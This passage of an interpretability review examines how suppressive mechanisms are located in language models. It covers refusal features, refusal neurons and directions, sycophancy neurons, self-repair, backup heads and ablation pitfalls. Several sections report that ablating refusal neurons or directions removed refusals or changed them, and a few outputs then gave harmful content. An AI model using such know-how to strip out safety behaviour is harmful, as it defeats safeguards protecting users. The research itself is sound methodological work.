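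To find a possible source, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at layer 17 of Tulu-3-8B and selected the feature that best identified sensitive questions. It was active on 28.6% of sensitive questions, less than 0.4% of moderate ones and none of the benign ones. The feature is highly selective, but it is inactive on about seven in ten of the questions it would need to suppress.

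Zahraei and colleagues then repeated the procedure with 30 autoencoders, each trained from a different random seed. They set the selected feature to zero and used the logit lens at layer 17 to calculate the average digit the model would give on the survey scale. For sensitive questions, this digit rose by 0.292 on average, but it rose in only 16 of the 30 seeds. In an earlier version of the model, taken after training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, it rose by 0.294 on average and in 19 of 30 seeds.

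All 30 autoencoders describe the same model, so the differences between seeds must come from how each one divides up the residual stream. One autoencoder may represent a signal with a single feature while another splits it among several, in which case removing only the best-matching one has little effect. Or the selected feature may only mark sensitive questions, with the suppression happening elsewhere. The results fit this second explanation quite well. Every seed produced a feature that identified sensitive questions about equally well, but only about half produced one whose removal raised the predicted digit, so the evidence for a detector is more stable than the evidence for a brake.

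The average effect can still be real. If 14 seeds contributed nothing or a negative amount, the other 16 must have averaged at least 0.55. But a claim about location should hold for most ways of decomposing the same activations. Otherwise, "feature 5505", a label from one of the autoencoders, names a result of one training run rather than a part of Tulu. Comparing the features' directions across seeds would help, as would removing every feature that points in roughly the same direction.

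Two of the controls are less informative than they seem. Removing the feature never changed the result for benign questions, but the feature isn't active on those questions, so removing it couldn't change anything. The chosen feature stood out from 50 random features by 36.9 standard deviations, but that comparison used a different autoencoder and a different measure. It supports the claim that one feature had a specific effect, but not the size or stability of that effect.

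The feature also did not appear in other models. In OLMo and Llama, the best candidates barely distinguished sensitive questions from others, and removing those candidates had no reliable effect. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that the feature is specific to one architecture, though the veto is more general.

Experiments on the written replies give some support to the general claim. Zahraei and colleagues found pairs of countries for which Tulu answered a question about one and refused the same question about the other. Copying the residual stream from the answered prompt at layer 18 turned 42 of 48 refusals into answers, while the reverse copy turned only 7 of 48 answers into refusals. Removing the refusal direction only at layer 17 eliminated every refusal, but removing random directions eliminated 88% of them, so most of that effect wasn't specific to the refusal direction. These interventions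 and the autoencoder all act on the residual stream, so they can't show whether attention heads or MLP layers write the veto.

### Fifty neurons and the wording of a refusal

To study refusal at the level of neurons, Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, scored every MLP neuron in Qwen3-4B. They compared harmful requests with versions in which they had swapped letters inside key words, and measured the refusal margin, averaged over several typical first words on each side. A neuron's score is

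score = (vₙ · w) × (change in aₙ between the two versions)

A neuron scores highly only if it responds to the change and its output also pushes the model towards or away from refusal. The 50 neurons with the largest scores, out of 350,208, are in layers 29 to 35. Setting their outputs to zero reduced the refusal margin by 64% on the 16 prompts used to find them and by 57% on 200 new prompts. Doing the same to 50 random neurons in those layers changed the margin by only 0.2%.

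The replies changed much less than the margin suggests. On 520 harmful requests, removing the 50 neurons altered the form of 80% of the responses, but only three responses gave harmful content, all with disclaimers. In 57% of cases, the model replaced a stock phrase such as "I'm unable to assist with that request" with a warning that the act was illegal or unethical. Another 18% became hedged or unclear. Liu and colleagues conclude that these neurons control which kind of refusal the model writes, while other parts of the model determine whether it refuses.

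Their own smaller test suggests the opposite. On the 16 original prompts, removing the same number of neurons turned 12 of 14 refusals into compliance. The replies were only 60 tokens long, and the test might have counted a warning as compliance if it didn't open with a stock refusal, but the conflict between the two results still needs explaining. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra, 2026) reports that small sets of MLP neurons can affect whether models refuse, not just how they phrase the refusal. The claim that neurons control only the wording is therefore unsettled.

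The role of neurons also varies between models. Removing the top 50 neurons lowered the refusal margin by 39% in both Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, but removing any number of them had no effect in Gemma-2-9B. Liu and colleagues suggest that attention in Gemma-2 cancels the neurons' contribution before it reaches the output. They also cite work on Llama-2 in which removing a single attention head greatly weakened refusal, so a brake that depends on neurons in one model may depend on heads in another.

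A neuron can score highly without affecting the behaviour. Liu and colleagues applied the method to eight behaviours in Qwen3-4B, including refusal, writing code and choosing a language. Removing the selected neurons changed the margin only for refusal and for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false claims. In SmolLM3-3B, removing neurons chosen for code generation made the model more likely to write code, so those neurons acted as a brake on it.

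The effect was most concentrated in Qwen3.5-2B, which corrected 51.5% of 200 false claims before ten neurons were removed and none afterwards. By the ablation test, these neurons are a brake on agreeing with false claims. Removing one of them changed one answer, removing another changed two, and removing both changed five, so their effects don't simply add. The neurons may mostly affect how the reply begins. When asked to confirm that London is the capital of France, the altered model first agreed, then said that the capital is Paris.

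### From "not a head" to "an MLP layer"

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) directly tested the inference that a brake not found in any attention head sits in an MLP layer. Patching the residual stream had shown that something in the deep layers lowered the probability of the correct answer. Attention mostly promoted that answer, with only a small suppressive side effect, so the paper predicted that MLPs in layers 28 to 35 were responsible. Patching the output of each MLP layer at the last position produced no suppression of comparable size, and the paper rejected the prediction.

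The researchers patched the MLP layers one at a time, so several layers might still suppress the answer together. They also could not rule out that the effect arises from the final normalisation, as it does with entropy neurons. So ruling out attention heads had not shown where the brake was.

Finding no responsible head is weak evidence for an MLP brake. The evidence is stronger if researchers try the same intervention on both heads and MLP layers, and it changes the behaviour only when applied to the MLP layers, as in the experiments on injected thoughts. It is also stronger if they have removed heads in groups, not just one at a time. But they can only show that the brake is in the MLP layers by intervening on those layers and comparing the effect with that of intervening on random neurons or layers.

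Even a confirmed MLP brake may depend on attention for the signal that activates it. When Liu and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, all the weight changes above their threshold were in the attention layers, and none were in the 50 refusal neurons they had identified. They infer that these neurons, which produce the refusal, existed before safety training, and that the training changed attention so that it sends them signals about harmful requests.

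## What does it show when removing a head changes nothing?

Researchers sometimes remove attention heads one at a time, find that none of them changes the behaviour much, and conclude that the brake is distributed over many heads. The conclusion may be right. Gao and Gao's label-suppressing heads were a group of this kind, but the evidence came from removing them together. If every single removal has little effect, there are at least five other possible explanations:

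- Two heads do the same job and either one is enough, so nothing changes until both are gone. This is redundancy.
- Later components change their output when the head is missing and make up for part of the loss. This is self-repair.
- The brake is in the MLP layers or acts through the final normalisation, and no head is responsible.
- The head has an effect, but the measure is too coarse or the sample too small to reveal it.
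- The intervention failed, because the replacement output still carried the signal that the researcher meant to remove.

The usual argument for a distributed brake is a lower bound on the number of heads involved. If removing the whole brake would raise the margin by M nats, and removing any one head raises it by at most u nats, the brake needs at least M/u heads. This assumes that the heads' effects add up, which isn't true under redundancy or self-repair. It also assumes that heads supply all of M and that the researcher has measured u correctly.

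In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) show that the effects of removing heads can be far from additive. On their Mary-and-John prompts, GPT-2 small preferred the correct name by a logit difference of 2.57. Removing all three name movers, the heads that copy "Mary", changed this by only 0.28, because eight backup heads took over. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Although these heads promote the answer rather than suppress it, a brake with backups would be just as hard to find.

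A null result is more useful when it is reported with the largest effect the test could have missed. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) tried to make Qwen2.5-7B add when the prompt asked it to subtract, by adding a direction to its residual stream. None of the 32 replies gave the sum. The true rate could still be as high as 10.9%, but the result excludes the 30% that the test plan had set as its reference effect. Similarly, if the interval for the effect of removing a head reaches 0.06 nats, the test excludes an effect of 0.5 nats. It can't distinguish a head that contributes 0.05 nats to a brake shared by twenty heads from a head that contributes nothing.

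### How self-repair hides a head

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3 through self-repair. The signs are reversed for a brake. If a head contributes −0.5 and removing it raises the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.3, and the head looks less than half as strong as it is.

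Rushing and Nanda replaced the outputs of single heads with outputs from unrelated text. In Pythia-1B, tested on a million tokens of its training data, the model partly compensated for the loss of many heads. They found the same in the later layers of other models. This compensation, called self-repair, varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes the model overcompensated and predicted the next token better without the head. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation, but they and other researchers identified several things that contribute to it.

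In 2023, McDougall and colleagues had explained part of it by copy suppression. Without the name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10 in GPT-2 small have little to oppose. To measure how much this matters, McDougall and colleagues removed the three name movers and compared each later head's direct contribution before (x) and after (y):

share of self-repair = (y − x) / (sum of y − x over all later components)

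The two negative heads together accounted for 39%, though this figure is for one narrow task in one small model. Backup heads contributed differently. They raise the logit of any name they attend to, but they attend less to a name when the name movers are copying it. When the name movers are removed, the backup heads attend to "Mary" more and copy it themselves.

One brake can also compensate when another is removed. Head 10.7 makes a copied word less likely before head 11.10 acts, so 11.10 has less to suppress. If a researcher removes 10.7, 11.10 receives a stronger prediction and suppresses it more. The change in the model's output therefore understates how much 10.7 normally suppresses the word. In a model with several such heads in successive layers, removing any one of them might change very little.

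Some self-repair needs no response from any head or MLP layer. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream shorter, so the final normalisation divides it by a smaller number (S′ instead of S) and every remaining logit grows:

change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct contribution

In an invented example, the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.20 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.50. The same formula works for a margin.

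Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. They limited each token's share to between 0 and 100% before averaging, and they call the result a rough indication. Elsewhere in the paper they describe it as up to about 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. Zero ablation, which sets a head's output to zero, disturbs the normalisation most. For one head in Pythia-160M, it lowered S on every token they examined, while substituting output from other text lowered S on about 91% of tokens.

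Some neurons also partly cancel a head's effect, and stop doing so when the head is removed. Suppose a head adds x to a logit, and a later neuron that responds to the head's output subtracts 0.7x. Removing the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Rushing and Nanda found neurons that behave like this in the last MLP layers of several models. On more than 40% of the tokens where head 30.8 of Llama-7B had its largest direct effects, a single neuron made up for at least a tenth of the head's effect. But different neurons compensate on different prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, any given neuron ranked among the ten largest compensators on at most 16% of the tokens tested.

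### Does ablation only release what was already there?

Copy-suppression heads and these neurons oppose a signal before anyone removes its source. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, October 2026) proposes that self-repair in general works this way, with later components always opposing a signal in proportion to its strength. Ablating the source then merely lifts that opposition. The alternative is that a backup stays idle until another component is lost. An ordinary ablation can't distinguish these accounts because it compares only two states of the model, so Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal's strength in steps.

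They asked four chat models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, to judge whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In every model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for between 53 and 57% of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues call these neurons the core. They set the core's activation to

v = m − (λ/2) Δ

where m is the midpoint between the core's activations on the two partner statements, and Δ is its activation on the partner minus its activation on the current statement. The number λ is the dose. At λ = 1, the core has its normal activation. At λ = 0, it has the same activation for both statements and can't distinguish them. At λ = −1, it has the activation that belongs to the partner.

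They then measured the contribution E of a later direction, usually the output vector of an MLP neuron. E is the amount by which the margin for the correct verdict falls when the direction's activation takes the value it would have on the partner statement. To get that value, they apply the same dose to the partner. If E is negative, the direction works against the correct verdict. The proposed law is

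E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the direction's contribution when the core carries no information about the verdict, so this contribution comes from other sources. The slope γ is the change in E per unit of dose. Ahmad and colleagues call a direction a counterweight if its slope is negative and a relay if it is positive.

For neuron 8773 in layer 31 of Mistral-7B, own is −0.393 and γ is −0.398, in nats:

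| Dose λ | Core's signal | E(λ) = own + γλ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | normal | −0.393 − 0.398 = −0.791 |
| 0 | absent | −0.393 |
| −1 | reversed | −0.393 + 0.398 = +0.005 |

In the intact model, this neuron lowers the margin by 0.79 nats, and about half of that is its response to the core. Without the core's signal, it lowers the margin by only 0.39 nats. According to the law, the neuron follows the same line throughout, but a researcher who compared only these two states would see its contribution rise by 0.40 nats and might call this repair.

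Of the 81 directions the core could influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero: 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes indistinguishable from zero and six narrowly missed the threshold. The ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold for other components, because Ahmad and colleagues selected directions that strongly raise or lower words related to truth and falsity.

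They fitted each line to measurements at λ = 1, 0 and −1, then tested it at λ = ½ and −½. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation in the new measurements, depending on the model. The typical error was 9% of the range over which a direction's contribution varied.

They also applied the law to GPT-2 small, using name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Seven of the ten later heads in the published circuit followed it, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.886, which was seven times as large in magnitude as the next. This fits the earlier finding that head 10.7 suppresses what other heads copy.

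### What the law leaves open

The test doses lie between the doses used for fitting, so the results show a smooth response but not necessarily a linear one. Interpolating between neighbouring measurements predicted the new ones better than the fitted line did, though the curvature was small. When Ahmad and colleagues pushed the core beyond λ = −1, the responses levelled off and the law no longer held. An abrupt switch looks unlikely for most of these directions, but a gradual one would be hard to exclude with five doses.

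A counterweight can also act as a backup rather than a brake. The negative slope means that a direction's contribution rises as the core's signal weakens, but the contribution can be positive throughout. For neuron 4907 in layer 24 of Mistral-7B, own is +0.095 and γ is −0.093. The law gives it a contribution of +0.002 nats in the intact model, +0.095 when the core's signal is absent and +0.188 when the signal is reversed. Like a backup, this neuron does almost nothing until the core fails and then supports the correct verdict. In GPT-2 small, head 10.0 has a negative slope even though it is a name mover that promotes the correct name. Because the law fits some backups as well as brakes, it is better evidence that the response is gradual than that every compensating component opposes the answer in the intact model.

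There is some evidence that the slopes are a property of the model rather than an artifact of the experiment. The better a direction's input weights line up with what the core writes, the larger its slope tends to be, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. But the weights don't predict the slope's sign, and their alignment correlates with a direction's effect in the intact model about as well as with its slope.

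The name task gives weaker support than the slope for head 10.7 suggests. When Ahmad and colleagues excluded the intact model's measurement, two of the later heads no longer had reliable slopes, and a head that comes before the name movers, and so can't respond to them, appeared to have a reliable slope. They also acknowledge that their results don't rule out components that are unresponsive to the signal in the intact model and become active only after an ablation.

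Even if the law turns out to be only approximate, the dose helps to explain failed interventions. Any replacement value v for the core corresponds to a dose:

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Replacing a component's output with its output on another prompt from the same task leaves the signal in place, with a dose close to 1, if both prompts have the same answer. With two equally common answers, this happens about half the time. Mean ablation has an average dose near zero when the two answers are equally common, but the dose can be extreme for pairs with similar activations, because the formula divides by the difference between those activations. In GPT-2 small, mean ablation put head 9.6 outside the normal range on 40% of prompt pairs and head 9.9 outside it on 8%. Averaging over prompts can therefore mix cases where the ablation removed nothing with cases where it did much more than remove the signal.

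### Heads that pass the usual tests for a role

Researchers can also read too much into a positive result. Quirke examined attention heads in three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using questions about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. Researchers often assign a head a role when it passes three tests:

- Removing the head damages the behaviour.
- A simple classifier can read the relevant information from the head's output.
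- Restoring the head's normal output in the same prompt repairs the damage.

Quirke added a fourth test, copying the head's output into a prompt that asks for a different operation. If the head carries the instruction to add, copying its output into a subtraction problem should push the model towards the sum.

Five heads in Qwen2.5-7B seemed to matter mainly for questions about clock times. Removing them lowered the correct answer's log-probability by 1.88 nats on those questions and by at most 0.49 on other kinds. For the leading head, head 0 in layer 0, restoring its normal output on the words of the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from removing it. But when Quirke copied its output from an addition problem into a subtraction problem, the score of the addition problem's answer rose by 1.21 nats. When both problems used the same operation, the score of the source problem's answer rose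 by 1.34. The head was carrying something about the prompt in general, and the experiment gave no sign that it carried the operation.

The transfer test covered about eight of the fifteen combinations of model and question type, and none of the heads produced a clean transfer. These failures are also null results, so Quirke checked whether the method could detect a transferable signal. Adding a known task direction to a prompt that didn't specify the task raised success on a comparison task from 27% to 80%. The same direction had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for something else. In a small transformer trained for the purpose, the method could replace one operation with another, but only one of three training runs had formed a strong signal to move. The test can therefore detect some transferable signals, but might miss the kind these heads would carry.

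Quirke's heads support correct answers, but the same caution applies to brakes. If removing a head makes a forbidden word more likely, the head was suppressing that word on those prompts. That doesn't show that the head carries the information that the word is forbidden, or that copying its output into another prompt would suppress the word there.

### Two measurement traps

Direct logit attribution can mislead when later components remove what earlier ones wrote. Suppose an early head writes a vector that later layers use for another purpose, and this vector happens to add 0.6 to an answer's logit. A head after those layers then removes the vector, which contributes −0.6. The attribution shows a strong promoter and an equally strong brake, but their effects cancel. Removing the early head also leaves the logit unchanged, because the later head then has nothing to remove. Removing only the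 later head raises the logit by 0.6, so it passes the ablation test for a brake even though it was only removing a vector that was no longer needed.

Opposite contributions don't prove that one head is responding to the other. Rushing and Nanda point out that a third component could be driving both. In that case, the later head would keep subtracting 0.6 after the early head was removed, and the logit would fall by the early head's full contribution. To test whether the later head is responding to the early one, researchers can alter the early head's output and check whether the later head's output changes.

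The second trap concerns directions. Quirke cites work by Makelov, Lange and Nanda showing that patching part of an activation can change the output through a dormant pathway, one the model doesn't use on the original prompts. Suppose the activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 when the model suppresses a behaviour and −1 when it doesn't, but no later component uses it. The second is 0 on all of these prompts, but changing it would change the behaviour.

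The direction D = (1, 1)/√2 combines the two. It separates the two groups of prompts because its first component does. If a researcher copies the value along D from a suppressed prompt into an unsuppressed one, the activation changes from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The change in the second component changes the behaviour, so D looks like a brake. But if the researcher copies the whole activation, the result is (1, 0) and the behaviour stays the same.

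This trap matters when no single head has an effect, because a researcher who then finds a powerful direction may infer that many heads write it. In this example, no head changes the second number, so no heads write the brake. Copying the whole activation as well as the part along D would expose the problem. Ahmad and colleagues note that other researchers contest the claim that subspace patching works through dormant pathways. Each direction has to be tested individually to see whether it does so.

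### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations predict different results when researchers remove more than one head, prevent later components from responding, or extend the search to MLP layers:

| Explanation | Removing larger and larger groups of heads | Removing one head while later components keep their original outputs | Removing MLP neurons or layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many heads each suppress a little | The behaviour increases steadily | A small effect, about the same as before | Little effect |
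| A few redundant heads | Nothing, then a jump when the last one goes | No effect if the heads act through later components | Little effect |
| Self-repair | More effect than the single removals add up to | A larger effect than before | May reveal the components that compensate |
| A brake outside attention | No more effect than removing matched heads | No effect | The behaviour increases |

Real models can combine these patterns. A distributed brake may also repair itself, for instance, as the Llama heads that suppress labels probably do.

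Removing groups is only informative if the groups contain the right heads. Gong and colleagues find backups by asking how much more a head matters once a chosen set of other heads is gone:

growth = (size of the effect of removing the head after the set is gone) − (size of the effect of removing it from the intact model)

With the three name movers as the set, this method ranked a documented backup above another head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely idle backup can look identical to an irrelevant head in the intact model, so measuring single heads in that model cannot always distinguish them. Their method needs a starting set of heads, which a researcher with only null results doesn't have. For a brake, one could start with the heads that write most strongly against the answer.

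They also used a stricter control than a random group of heads from the same layers. They searched 5,000 sets of three heads and chose the 16 sets that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and how far removing them shifted the model's output. With these sets removed, the method found the backups no better than chance. The backups were therefore responding to the loss of the name movers, not just to damage of a similar size.

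Removing more heads doesn't always have a larger effect. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) replaced the outputs of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small with those from sentences containing unrelated names. The logit difference fell by 3.68. It fell by about 4.7 when they replaced only the outputs of the 26 heads in the name circuit, so the other heads were, on balance, lowering the logit difference once the circuit's outputs had been replaced. Recording the logit difference as the group of replaced heads grows would reveal such brakes, which a single large removal can hide.

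Whether a head appears to matter also depends on the direction of patching. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that replacing a head's output in a normal run includes the effect of its interactions with the rest of the model, while restoring its output in a corrupted run does not. The first method makes backup heads look unimportant because other heads still perform the same function. The second misses heads that are useful only in combination, such as those that detect the repeated name. With unrelated names in the corrupted prompts, the correlation between the two rankings of heads was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. A null result from both methods is therefore stronger evidence than a null result from only one.

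Researchers can test for self-repair directly by keeping later components at the outputs they had in the intact model. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the heads their method had identified as backups, the preference for the correct name dropped sharply, which confirmed that the backups had been making up for the loss. Rushing and Nanda recommend freezing the normalisation as well, or avoiding zero ablation. But freezing everything would also block a brake that works by redirecting later heads' attention, so it is safer to freeze one group of components at a time.

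Graded doses can reveal that one component is hiding another's effect. In Ahmad and colleagues' test on GPT-2 small, the response of negative head 11.10 to the name movers fell and then rose, with no reliable slope. When they applied the dose to head 10.7 as well, the response became nearly linear and its slope steepened from −0.070 to −0.270. Head 10.7 had been absorbing most of the change before it reached 11.10. Measuring the signal at each dose also shows whether the intervention worked, so researchers don't mistake a failed ablation for an irrelevant head.

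All of these tests can miss the brake if they include only attention heads. In Ahmad and colleagues' true-or-false task, 49 of the 68 directions with reliable slopes were single MLP neurons and 18 came from attention heads. The core consisted of MLP neurons in all four models. Removing only heads, however many at once, would have missed the main source of the verdict.
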